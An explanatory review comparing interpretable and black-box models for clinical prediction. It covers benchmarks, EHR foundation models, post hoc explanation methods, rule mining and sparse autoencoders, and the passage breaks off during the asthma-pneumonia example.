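TabICL is a large network pretrained to work with tables in general. It takes the training records as input when it makes a prediction, so it needs no separate training for each task.

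With two answers removed, TabICL would correctly rank 844 out of 1,000 pairs of people in which only one had had a heart attack, compared with 843 for the EBM and 840 or 841 for logistic regression. Before running the tests, the researchers decided to treat a difference of less than 0.005, or 5 pairs in 1,000, as unimportant. The EBM met that standard against all nine other models.

The two removed answers were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Both can result from a heart attack, because doctors investigate the heart afterwards. This problem is called target leakage, where a model partly relies on consequences of the outcome it appears to predict. That information wouldn't be available in time to be useful. Removing the two answers lowered every model's AUC by 0.049 to 0.051, more than ten times the gap of 0.0045 between the best and worst of the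 ten models.

Removing angina may be too strict for some purposes, because angina can also come years before a heart attack, and a doctor trying to forecast one would want to know about it. The survey doesn't record which came first. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that researchers could reasonably choose different variables to exclude, but the interpretable models were about as accurate as the black-box models in every version they tried.

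Another choice about the data also had a larger effect than the choice of model. Adding artificial patients with the rare outcome, a common way to balance training data, reduced an AUC from 0.843 to 0.809. When the team applied the original models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, AUCs fell by less than 0.002. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

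Models with equal AUCs can still disagree about individual patients. The EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based black boxes, but at only 0.83 with those of the two pretrained networks. Some of that difference may come from the probability scales, because the team gave heart attacks extra weight when training the other models but not the networks. At the team's screening cut-off, the EBM identified 89.0% of men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of women who had, and XGBoost had nearly the same gap.

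The survey is a fairly easy test for readable models because most of its questions have a few fixed answers, which limits how complicated the numerical relationships in the data can be. The task was also to identify people who had survived a past heart attack, and the models might rank differently if the task were to predict new ones.

### Which readable model to compare

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets from many fields. Four methods are counted twice because they were used both to predict numbers and to sort cases into two classes. The study shows how much the choice of readable model can matter, but it can't show that readable models match opaque ones, because none of the 16 was a black box.

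On the 137 datasets with a numeric outcome, EBMs ranked first and ordinary linear models did much worse. EBMs also led slightly on the 79 datasets with two classes, where most other methods performed about equally well. A study that uses linear regression as its only readable model may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a readable model loses, especially when the outcome is a number such as days in hospital.

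Billa and colleagues deleted columns and rows with missing values and lost very little data. Deleting incomplete records from the 2022 heart survey would have removed 42.9% of the people, and hospital records also have gaps, so the rankings may not hold for either kind of data.

Some direct evidence also comes from outside medicine. According to Billa and colleagues, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, though mainly for generalized additive models.

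Hospital data can produce a larger gap than the survey did. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) used MIMIC-IV to predict which patients would return to hospital. In 62,285 test cases, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.675, LightGBM 0.689 and XGBoost 0.696. The 95% intervals for logistic regression and XGBoost didn't overlap.

The gap of 0.021 could matter to a hospital. At the cut-offs the study used, XGBoost identified 64.1% of the patients who returned and logistic regression identified 59.9%. Out of 1,000 such patients, XGBoost would find 42 more. About 28% of each model's alerts were correct, so those 42 patients would come with roughly 110 more false alerts.

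An EBM might have closed part of the gap, but the study didn't include one. In the heart survey, the EBM closed about 70% of the small gap between logistic regression and TabICL.

Some hospitals would gain from a readable model even if it isn't the most accurate one available. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) compared XGBoost with a readable score for predicting falls in hospital. XGBoost performed better, but the readable score still improved substantially on the tool the hospital already used.

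### How black boxes learn from long histories

A table usually has one row per patient and a fixed set of columns, so the order and timing of events are easily lost. Two patients may both be recorded as having a high kidney test result, even though one patient's results have been stable for ten years and the other's have doubled in six months.

EHR foundation models keep the order of events in a patient's history. A program first turns each history into a chronological list of codes, such as "office visit, high blood pressure, blood pressure drug, three months pass, emergency visit". Like Curiosity, the network then trains by predicting the next event. It assigns a probability to each possible event, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability it gives to the one that happened.

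Researchers can use such a network to predict a disease in two main ways. They can count how often the disease occurs in simulated futures, so if three of 60 futures include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 5%. They can also train the network further on patients with known outcomes, which makes the final stage supervised.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*. They trained a network, ReClaim, on 43.8 billion events in the insurance claims of more than 200 million enrollees. Claims include diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but no test results. The team then tested how well ReClaim predicted first diagnoses at least a year ahead, and compared it with Delphi, an earlier network of the same kind, and with a separate LightGBM model for each disease.

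| Test data | ReClaim | Delphi | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims from 2008 to 2022** | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.663 |
| **Claims from 2023 onwards** | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.504 |
| **Stanford hospital records** | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.647 |
| **Yale hospital records** | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

The figures are average AUCs over more than 1,000 diseases. The Delphi network (Delphi-2M) covers a similar range of diseases, and Ma and colleagues say that it came close to the accuracy of specialized single-disease models despite its modest size. ReClaim's lead over Delphi was clear in the claims data but much smaller in the Yale records.

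ReClaim and LightGBM are both black boxes, so the gap of 0.093 between them in the first row does not show how much accuracy a readable model would lose. A readable model might do worse than LightGBM, or it might do better on rare diseases, because a flexible program can easily overfit when it has few cases to learn from. ReClaim's lead over LightGBM was largest for rare diseases, at 0.169. LightGBM did at least as well as ReClaim for about a fifth of all diseases.

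LightGBM's score of 0.504 on the later claims is also suspicious because it is about what guessing would achieve. The same approach scored around 0.64 in two hospital systems with different kinds of records, so a problem with how the later data were prepared seems more plausible than medicine changing enough by 2023 to make the approach useless. The hospital results, which suggest a gap of 0.06 to 0.08, are probably a better guide.

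The second stage of training produced most of ReClaim's accuracy. Before that stage, the network had learned from billions of events without a chosen outcome, and it scored 0.618, lower than LightGBM, which was trained to predict the outcome from the start.

### A closer comparison on long histories

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, simulated patients' futures instead. Their Comet models, also known as Curiosity, learned from 115 billion events in the records of 118 million patients in Epic Cosmos, which combines records from 310 health systems. The team tested them on 78 tasks against supervised linear or logistic regression, XGBoost and neural network models.

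The largest Comet model generally matched or outperformed the best of these, but the results varied by task. The table gives some of the AUCs.

| Task | Best supervised model | Largest Comet model |
|---|---|---|
| **Return to hospital within 30 days** | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| **Heart failure getting worse within two years** | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| **First diagnosis of dementia within two years** | 0.933 | 0.921 |
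| **First heart attack within two years** | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| **Stroke within three years in patients with high blood fats** | 0.879 | 0.837 |

The supervised models had higher AUCs than Comet on five of the six tests of predicting new disease. This may be partly because Comet estimates each patient's risk from 60 simulated futures, so the lowest risk above zero it can give is 1.7%, while fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease. Patients with true risks of 0.2% and 1% will often both get a score of zero, so Comet can't rank them. Comet did better on all six tests on a measure that gives more weight to the patients ranked at highest risk, so it may be more useful for choosing a small group to follow up.

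For most tasks, Waxler and colleagues report only the best supervised score, which could belong to any of the three types. The exception is predicting how long patients would stay in hospital, which provides the most direct comparison between a readable model and a foundation model.

| Model | Average error in days |
|---|---|
| **Linear regression** | 3.67 |
| **XGBoost** | 3.57 |
| **Supervised neural network** | 3.34 |
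| **Largest Comet model** | 2.85 |

Comet's average error was 0.82 days (22%) lower than linear regression's. Switching from linear regression to XGBoost accounts for only 0.1 days of that difference, which suggests that replacing a readable formula with a black box doesn't help much unless the black box can also use the sequence of events.

The comparison may still overstate Comet's advantage. A few patients stay in hospital for a very long time, which pulls the average stay above the median. Ordinary linear regression predicts the average, while Waxler and colleagues used the median of Comet's simulated stays, which is the better choice when models are scored by the average size of their errors. An interpretable model that predicted the median and fitted curves instead of straight lines would probably have come closer to Comet's accuracy.

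### When a high score comes from repetition

Long patient histories create a problem that resembles target leakage. Doctors record chronic conditions repeatedly, so a model can score well by repeating what is already in the record. Suppose a clinic records high blood pressure 1,000 times in a year, and 950 of those entries are for patients who already had the diagnosis. A program that copies old diagnoses will predict 95% of the entries but none of the 50 new cases.

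Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) with RAVEN, a network trained on the records of more than a million patients in New York. During training, a diagnosis counts less each time it reappears. At the setting the team chose, a diagnosis that has already appeared three times counts an eighth as much as a new one.

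The team also measured the share of correctly flagged patients whom RAVEN flagged no later than their first recorded diagnosis of the disease. The strongest setting nearly doubled this share for heart attacks, but it tended to lower the overall score for predicting diagnoses, including repeat ones. Researchers who chose a model by that score would therefore have picked one that gave fewer early warnings.

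ReClaim's results and Comet's six tests of new disease count only first diagnoses, so repetition can't explain them. But a record can reveal a disease before the diagnosis is recorded. If a doctor suspects cancer and orders a scan, a network may base its prediction on the order. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether some of Comet's early warnings reflect tests that doctors were already doing. Ma and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, reduced this risk by leaving at least a year between the prediction and the diagnosis.

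Gao and colleagues also compared RAVEN with logistic regression and boosted trees that used only basic facts such as age, sex and number of visits. For predicting heart failure within two years in people aged 45 or over, RAVEN had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.739 for the better of the other two models. Those two models had no information about which diseases the patients had, so the gap reflects the value of the medical history more than that of an opaque model.

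In the Stanford records, however, the best supervised model trained on Stanford patients had a higher AUC than RAVEN for each of six diseases (0.885 versus 0.786 for pancreatic cancer). RAVEN was at a disadvantage because it had not trained on any Stanford patients and could use only a quarter of the rows in their data. Still, a hospital with plenty of its own outcome data may do better with a model trained on that data than with a foundation model from elsewhere.

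### How the gap depends on the data

For small tables of well-chosen variables, a hospital should expect to lose little or no accuracy by using a good interpretable model. The readmission study suggests that plain logistic regression can lose up to about 0.02 in AUC, so it makes sense to try an EBM before deciding that a black box is necessary.

Black boxes probably have an advantage with long histories, but its size is uncertain because none of the tests of ReClaim, Comet or RAVEN included an EBM. Researchers could give an EBM readable summaries of the history, such as the change in a kidney test over six months or the time since the last hospital stay. These would recover some of the information about order and timing, but people would have to decide in advance which summaries might matter, which isn't necessary with a network.

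There is less evidence on free text. Gao and colleagues wrote out patients' coded histories as text and gave them to MedGemma, a medical language model, which had an average AUC of 0.659 compared with RAVEN's 0.780. This tests whether a language model can work with lists of codes, and is only weak evidence about how it would handle doctors' notes. The benchmark that compared PDD with neural networks used real discharge summaries but included no readable supervised model. Such a model could weight each word, but would struggle with phrases like "no sign of infection", where one word reverses the meaning of another.

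The case for readable models is weakest for images, which the experiments cited in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* don't include. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how each pixel affects the prediction. A readable model could use the width of a lung nodule or the smoothness of its edge, but it would need those measurements first. If a neural network makes them, that step is opaque even when the rest of the model is easy to read.

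## Can a black box be explained, or paired with readable rules?

Hospitals might not have to choose between accuracy and readability if researchers could explain a black box's predictions or combine the black box with readable rules. Post hoc explanations can reveal faults in a black box, but they often don't show how it combines facts and can rank those facts in the wrong order. Using a black box to help design a readable model seems more promising, because researchers can then test that model on held-out patients.

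### Three explanations of one prediction

Suppose a black box estimates the risk of death in hospital from only two facts:

| Kidney function | Blood pressure | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Normal | 10% |
| **Poor** | Normal | 20% |
| **Normal** | Low | 20% |
| **Poor** | Low | 60% |

A patient with poor kidney function and low blood pressure has a predicted risk of 60%. The three methods below measure how much each fact contributed to that prediction.

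Feature permutation replaces one fact about the patient with the corresponding fact about a random patient and measures how much the prediction changes. If 80% of patients have normal kidneys, swapping kidney function lowers the predicted risk from 60% to 20% in 80% of swaps, an average change of 32 points. If half of patients have normal blood pressure, swapping blood pressure changes the risk by only 20 points on average. Kidney function therefore ranks first, although both facts play the same role in the model. Researchers usually average these changes over many patients to rank facts for the whole model.

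SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adds the patient's facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the predicted risk. If poor kidney function comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 20% to 60%, or 40 points. Its average is 25 points, and low blood pressure also gets 25. The starting risk of 10% plus these two averages equals 60%.

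Integrated gradients works on models whose inputs can change smoothly, such as neural networks. It moves all the facts together from a baseline, here a patient with neither problem, to the patient's actual values, and measures how steeply the risk rises with each fact along the way. If k and b run from 0 (normal) to 1 (the patient's value), one smooth version of the table is:

risk = 10 + 10k + 10b + 30kb

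The slope for kidney function is 10 + 30b, which rises from 10 to 40 along the path and averages 25. So integrated gradients gives the same result as SHAP here, but the two can differ in larger models, and both depend on the choice of baseline.

These contributions add up correctly but don't show that most of the risk comes from having both problems at once. A doctor who reads "low blood pressure: +25 points" might expect a risk of 35% if the reading turned out to be a mistake, but the model would give 20%. An EBM has this problem only if it includes a term for the pair, because otherwise a given blood pressure always adds the same amount to the score.

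The contributions also describe the model rather than the causes of the patient's risk, so a treatment that raises blood pressure won't necessarily lower that risk. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume causality when a system explains its predictions.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its prediction. Nobody can read that process directly, so researchers change the input and see what happens to the prediction.

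Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes after removing the facts that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures the change when only those facts are kept. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. In the example, suppose an explanation names only poor kidney function. Resetting kidney function to normal lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, so comprehensiveness is 40 points. Keeping the poor kidney function and resetting blood pressure also lowers the risk to 20%, so sufficiency is 40 points, which is poor. An explanation that names both facts scores 50 points for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

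In the 2025 benchmark of PDD, Zhou and colleagues applied these tests to one of the neural networks that matched discharge summaries to diagnosis codes. They removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of features and averaged the results. A third test, sensitivity, added random noise to the top features. They used Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates feature contributions from slopes at random points between a patient's record and a baseline.

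| | Feature permutation | Gradient SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensiveness (higher is better)** | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.484 |
| **Sufficiency (lower is better)** | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.298 |
| **Sensitivity (higher is better)** | 0.591 | 0.584 | 0.563 |

Removing the features that permutation ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 51 percentage points on average. It's hard to tell how good this is, because the paper gives no scores for a random ranking. Deleting words also produces summaries unlike any the network was trained on, which could change the prediction by itself.

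Comprehensiveness scores depended far more on the diagnosis than on the choice of explanation method. With the permutation method, they ranged from 0.205 for high blood pressure to 0.999 for an underactive thyroid. A score of 0.999 means that removing even the top 1% of features, or two or three words out of 250, eliminated nearly all of the predicted probability. The network probably relied on a few telltale words for that diagnosis, which makes its predictions easy to explain. Doctors would most need help with predictions that draw on many weak clues, but these are harder to explain.

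Zhou and colleagues also tested the order of the rankings by altering the five highest-ranked features, then the next five, and so on. If a ranking is right, the effect should shrink at each step. For one of the codes for high blood fats, however, adding noise to the features ranked 21st to 30th by permutation had a larger effect than adding it to the features ranked just above them. The rankings from integrated gradients had more and larger reversals of this kind. Overlapping words may be part of the reason. If "sepsis" and "septic" carry the same information, shuffling either one alone changes little, so both can rank low even though the network depends on having one of them.

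An importance score can also hide whether a word makes a diagnosis more or less likely. "Hypothyroidism" ranked fairly high for predicting septicaemia, a serious blood infection. It may have ranked high because it was strong evidence against septicaemia, since hypothyroidism was itself one of the ten possible codes and each summary had only one. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that it ranked high because the two conditions often occur together.

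PDD's patterns avoid this ambiguity because they give a range for each feature, such as a low weight for the word "tablet" in summaries coded as septicaemia. Zhou and colleagues conclude that PDD makes up for the weaknesses of post hoc explanations. But they didn't score PDD on any of the three tests or ask clinicians to read its output, so the benchmark gives evidence of problems with the explanations but very little that PDD solves them.

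### Explanations of clinical tables

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on each of four public health datasets and tested explanations of its predictions from SHAP, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to the black box's predictions for slightly altered copies of one patient. Anchors looks for a rule, such as "over 45 and BMI above 30", whose matching patients nearly all get the same prediction from the black box.

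| | Caesarean section | Diabetic eye disease | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People in the dataset** | 26,284 | 1,151 | 569 | 520 |
| **LIME's formula gives the forest's yes/no answer** | 93.2% | 53.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| **LIME and SHAP agree on the order of top facts (1 = fully)** | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| **Share of people an Anchors rule covers** | 29% | 2% | 22% | 36% |

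For eye disease, LIME's formula matched the forest's prediction only slightly more than half the time. Its ranking of the top facts was also almost unrelated to SHAP's, so a doctor could get a different reason for the same prediction depending on which program the hospital used.

SHAP reproduced the forest's probabilities exactly in all four datasets. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the version they used, which works only for tree-based models, guarantees this mathematically. In the invented example, SHAP's contributions also added up to exactly 60%, but they did not show how the two facts combined.

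The Anchors rules were accurate but often narrow. For eye disease, the average rule had 11 conditions and covered 2% of people. Stricter settings raised this to 17 conditions and lowered coverage to 1%, making the average rule barely more general than a description of the patient. For breast cancer, two conditions were usually enough.

Qureshi and colleagues also report that tiny changes to a patient's data could produce a different Anchors rule. In their printed example, however, the first rule requires an age of at most 47.5 and the second an age above 58. Each rule must fit the patient it explains, and the added noise was far too small to change an age by ten years, so the two rules probably belong to different patients. If the same mistake affected the averages, Anchors may be more stable than the study suggests.

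The study included EBMs as a readable alternative. On the breast cancer data, the EBM classified 97.7% of patients correctly, more than any of the black boxes, so there was no need for a post hoc explanation. On the caesarean data it scored 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for the forest. Its explanations were also about twice as long as SHAP's. For breast cancer, an average of 28 terms were more than a tenth the size of the largest, compared with 14 for SHAP. An EBM can take more work to read than a SHAP chart, but it shows the whole calculation.

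### Should hospitals rely on explanations?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations can cause problems when doctors use them for decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing each model rigorously, both where it was built and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

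In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. If an explanation highlights the kidney on a scan, a doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Entries in a health record have clear meanings, so a doctor who learns that BMI and glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense.

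This reply is only partly convincing, because a highlighted fact can have a clear meaning even if the model didn't use it in the way the explanation suggests. The words in Zhou and colleagues' summaries had clear meanings, but their rankings didn't match their effects. The reply doesn't apply to images, for which the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes post hoc explanations as unstable, inconsistent and of limited fidelity.

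Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that hospitals can both test a model and explain it. Developers could use explanations to find and discard implausible models before an expensive trial. The two sides are closer here than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues also prefer a simple, readable model whenever possible, and they note that Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's overall behaviour.

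*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this use, an audit of three language models. The researchers invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, races and levels of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. They asked each model to estimate how well the patients' kidneys filtered blood, then fitted a standard kidney formula to the answers. An older version of that formula raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%, an adjustment that medical bodies have since rejected. In the fitted formulas, the increase was 15.3% for GPT-4, 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

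These models are now old, but the method would work on newer ones. Because the researchers assigned race at random, the average difference measures the effect of the race entry on the models' answers. A fault like this could lead doctors to miss kidney disease in Black patients. Developers can find the fault without a faithful explanation of any single prediction.

### Rules shown beside a prediction

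Another option is to let a black box make the prediction, then show the doctor rules mined from the data that point to the same outcome. Luo (2016), in *Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results*, did this with the winning model from a competition to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within a year. The model combined 12 sets of decision trees and had an AUC of 0.884.

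Luo mined rules from the same patients' records. One of them links a prescription for an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug) and a BMI of 35 or more to a diabetes diagnosis in the next year. Luo required each rule to have at most four conditions and to be right for at least half of the patients who met them, which gave 178,814 rules. Dropping longer rules that were less reliable than a shorter version left 16,193, and dropping those that were only slightly more reliable left 2,601. A diabetes specialist then listed the facts that could plausibly be related to diabetes, and removing rules that used any other facts left 415. Two other doctors each judged that about 98% of these made clinical sense.

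Among the patients whom the model correctly predicted would be diagnosed, 87.4% fitted at least one rule. Because the rules play no part in the prediction, the method doesn't reduce accuracy, but a rule can be true without reflecting how the model made its prediction.

Suppose the model flags a patient because their blood sugar has been rising, and the screen shows the rule about BMI and the ACE inhibitor. The rule may be correct about similar patients, but if this patient's BMI were changed to 25, the rule would no longer apply and the prediction might stay the same. Anchors checks its rules against the black box's predictions, whereas Luo checked rules against patients' outcomes. Luo's rules and the model share only the set of features they use.

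The specialist's filter makes the rules more sensible but could also hide the model's faults. If the model relied on something medically irrelevant, such as which clinic printed the form, the filter would remove any rule about it, and the doctor would see only plausible reasons for the prediction.

The rules could also make false alarms more convincing. Only 44.8% of the patients the model flagged were later diagnosed. Luo doesn't report how many of the others matched a rule, but a large share could have, because up to half of the patients who fit a rule don't get the diagnosis.

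The lists can also become far too long. In Luo's study, correctly flagged patients who matched at least one rule matched 41.7 on average. Zhang and Luo (2021) report more than 5,000 for an average patient in a later study of asthma, *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*. They therefore rank the rules and show the top few, preferring rules that are reliable, common among patients with the outcome, short, different from those already shown, and linked to something a doctor can do. None of these criteria measures whether the model used the facts in the rule.

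The rules may still be useful as advice. The 41.7 rules for a typical diabetes patient overlapped heavily and contained only about 3.5 different facts that a doctor could act on, such as obesity. A hospital could present these as the patient's risk factors without claiming that they explain the prediction.

### Using a black box to build a readable model

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used a black box to redesign a readable model, then made predictions with the readable one. They wanted to predict who would have a fall or related injury within a year among 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Scotland, and 3.85% of them had one. The readable model was a Cox model, a standard formula that multiplies a person's risk by a certain amount for each characteristic. Like logistic regression, it can represent curved relationships and combinations of characteristics only if someone adds them.

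The researchers trained a random survival forest, a black box made of many decision trees, and used SHAP to look for predictors that added little, had nonlinear effects or interacted with each other. Based on the results, they removed 15 of the 59 predictors from the Cox model, allowed curved effects for age, frailty, BMI and local deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one type of drug.

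| | Original Cox model | Redesigned Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| **59 facts: concordance** | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| **59 facts: number of parameters** | 73 | 70 |
| **409 facts: concordance** | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| **409 facts: number of parameters** | 423 | 129 |

With 59 facts, the redesigned model correctly ranked only four more pairs of people in every 1,000 (95% interval 1 to 7), so the gain is probably real but very small. The method was more useful with 409 facts, where it made the formula less than a third as long and slightly more accurate. The calibration slope, which is below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme, also improved from 0.846 to 0.952.

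This is safer than using SHAP to explain a prediction to a doctor. If the SHAP results had been misleading, the redesigned formula would probably have done worse on the held-out patients, and the researchers could have rejected it. A doctor who uses the final model doesn't need to trust SHAP or the forest.

Han and colleagues took the whole formula from a black box. They asked GPT-4 to estimate the ten-year cardiovascular risk of 20,000 invented patients, ten times each, and fitted a linear formula with 20 risk factors to its estimates. Among 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, the formula had a concordance of 0.736, compared with 0.726 for a standard American risk equation. Some of this advantage may come from the number of risk factors, because versions with fewer did worse. Still, the researchers got a competitive and readable formula without fitting it to any patient's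 outcome.

### Turning embeddings into rules

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules inside a neural network and translates them into medical terms. The researchers train a network to predict an outcome, and the network represents each patient as an embedding of 16 to 128 numbers. A small decision tree then finds rules in these numbers, such as "z5 above 0.44 and z11 at most −0.21 → diabetic". To translate a rule, the researchers find the five measurements that most influence the numbers in it. They use these measurements to build a tree with at most two conditions that picks out roughly the same patients. The example above became "glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and BMI above 29.8 → diabetic".

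The table compares these translated rules with rules mined directly from the measurements. The paper reports AUROC, which equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no rule.

| Dataset | Direct rules | Embedding rules | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diabetes in Pima women** | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| **Heart disease** | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| **Adrenoleukodystrophy (a rare nerve disease)** | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
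| **Income** | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| **Diabetes in a US survey** | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| **Return to hospital with diabetes** | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

Translated rules beat direct rules in five of the six datasets. In four, they also did much better than the embedding rules they were supposed to imitate, which is surprising. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues suggest that the translation step picks out measurements that work well together.

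A simpler explanation is that the translated rules cover more people: 15–40% of test patients, versus 5–15% for the embedding rules. Narrow rules score badly on balanced accuracy, as the rule linking drug A to finding B did, but a tree made of many such rules might still work well. A fairer test would compare whole trees, or search the original measurements directly for two-condition rules with similar coverage. The test also wasn't fully independent, because the researchers chose the measurements for the translated rules using the test patients' records, though not their outcomes.

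For heart disease, translating the embedding rules reduced their apparent accuracy from 0.985 to 0.717. The dataset has only 303 patients, about 60 of them in the test set, and the researchers warn that the 0.985 may be partly luck.

One of the translated heart rules also shows why readability matters. It predicts disease in patients whose heart rate rises above 149 during exercise and whose ST depression is 1.4 or less. ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical signal, and larger values suggest a poor blood supply to the heart. The rule seems backwards, perhaps because someone swapped the labels for healthy and ill patients. A cardiologist could notice this in seconds, but nobody could have noticed it in the original version, "z12 at most 0.15 and z1 above 0.33".

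### Mining patterns inside a network

A single number inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason networks are so hard to read. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that takes the numbers from one layer, x, and rewrites them as a longer list of features, z, most of which are zero for any one patient. It then uses z to rebuild the original numbers as closely as possible. Training minimizes:

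L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt numbers, x̂. The second adds up the sizes of all the features, and a larger λ forces more of them to zero. Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder can find more features than there are input numbers, and the features don't have to be at right angles. In principle, it could give each of the two invented diseases that cause breathlessness its own feature.

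In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built a sparse autoencoder into a neural network for tabular data. The model predicts with a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. The researchers name each feature by finding the training examples that activate it most strongly and mining a short rule that describes them. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
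|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| **Customers leaving** | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| **Credit risk** | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| **Spam** | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| **Forest type** | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| **Gestures** | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| **Cars** | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab came close to XGBoost on most datasets and clearly beat both readable models on the gestures dataset. None of the datasets is medical, and the comparison didn't include an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which might have closed some of the gap.

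XNNTab fails the stricter test of interpretability, that a person can read the whole path from input to output, though Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable. Its last step is a readable sum of features, but a neural network calculates those features, and the rules describe them only roughly. In the income data, the rule for one feature, "female, 18 or younger, and working 24 hours a week or less", covers only 24% of the examples that strongly activate it. The researchers couldn't find a rule for some other features.

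The features can also be as repetitive as mined rules. Three of them describe unmarried people with less education, with upper age limits of about 38, 35 and 32. Income predictions use 29 active features on average, and forest predictions use 115.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. They cite a study with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's original numbers. Peng and colleagues explain that an autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds these numbers, so a researcher who already knows what to look for should use the originals.

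When researchers don't know what to look for, they can use an autoencoder to list thousands of candidate concepts, then check which ones predict an outcome. The paper's successful examples include predicting whether people click on a headline and predicting a politician's party from a speech. Peng and colleagues propose similar searches for unknown predictors of health and for misleading shortcuts in existing medical models.

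As with other kinds of pattern mining, some of the results would be due to chance. The features may also change from one run to the next (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). Researchers could train several autoencoders on half of the patients, keep the features that recur, and test whether those features predict the outcome in the other half.

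## Why can a significant pattern mislead?

Even a pattern that isn't due to chance can mislead. Patients at the same hospital usually share doctors, admission rules and billing codes, and any of these can create an association that people mistake for a fact about disease. Sometimes people can spot the problem by reading the pattern. Other problems are easier to find by testing predictions in a different setting, and both checks miss a few.

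### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several programs to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still considered the networks too risky to use on patients.

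The reason was a rule from a less accurate program, which had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them immediately, some to intensive care. This early treatment seems to be why they died at a lower rate than other patients.

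Some invented figures show how this can happen. Assume that the two groups are otherwise equally ill.

| | Get intensive care | Die with intensive care | Die without it | Die overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asthma** | 90% | 6% | 15% | 6.9% |
| **No asthma** | 20% | 4% | 10% | 8.8% |

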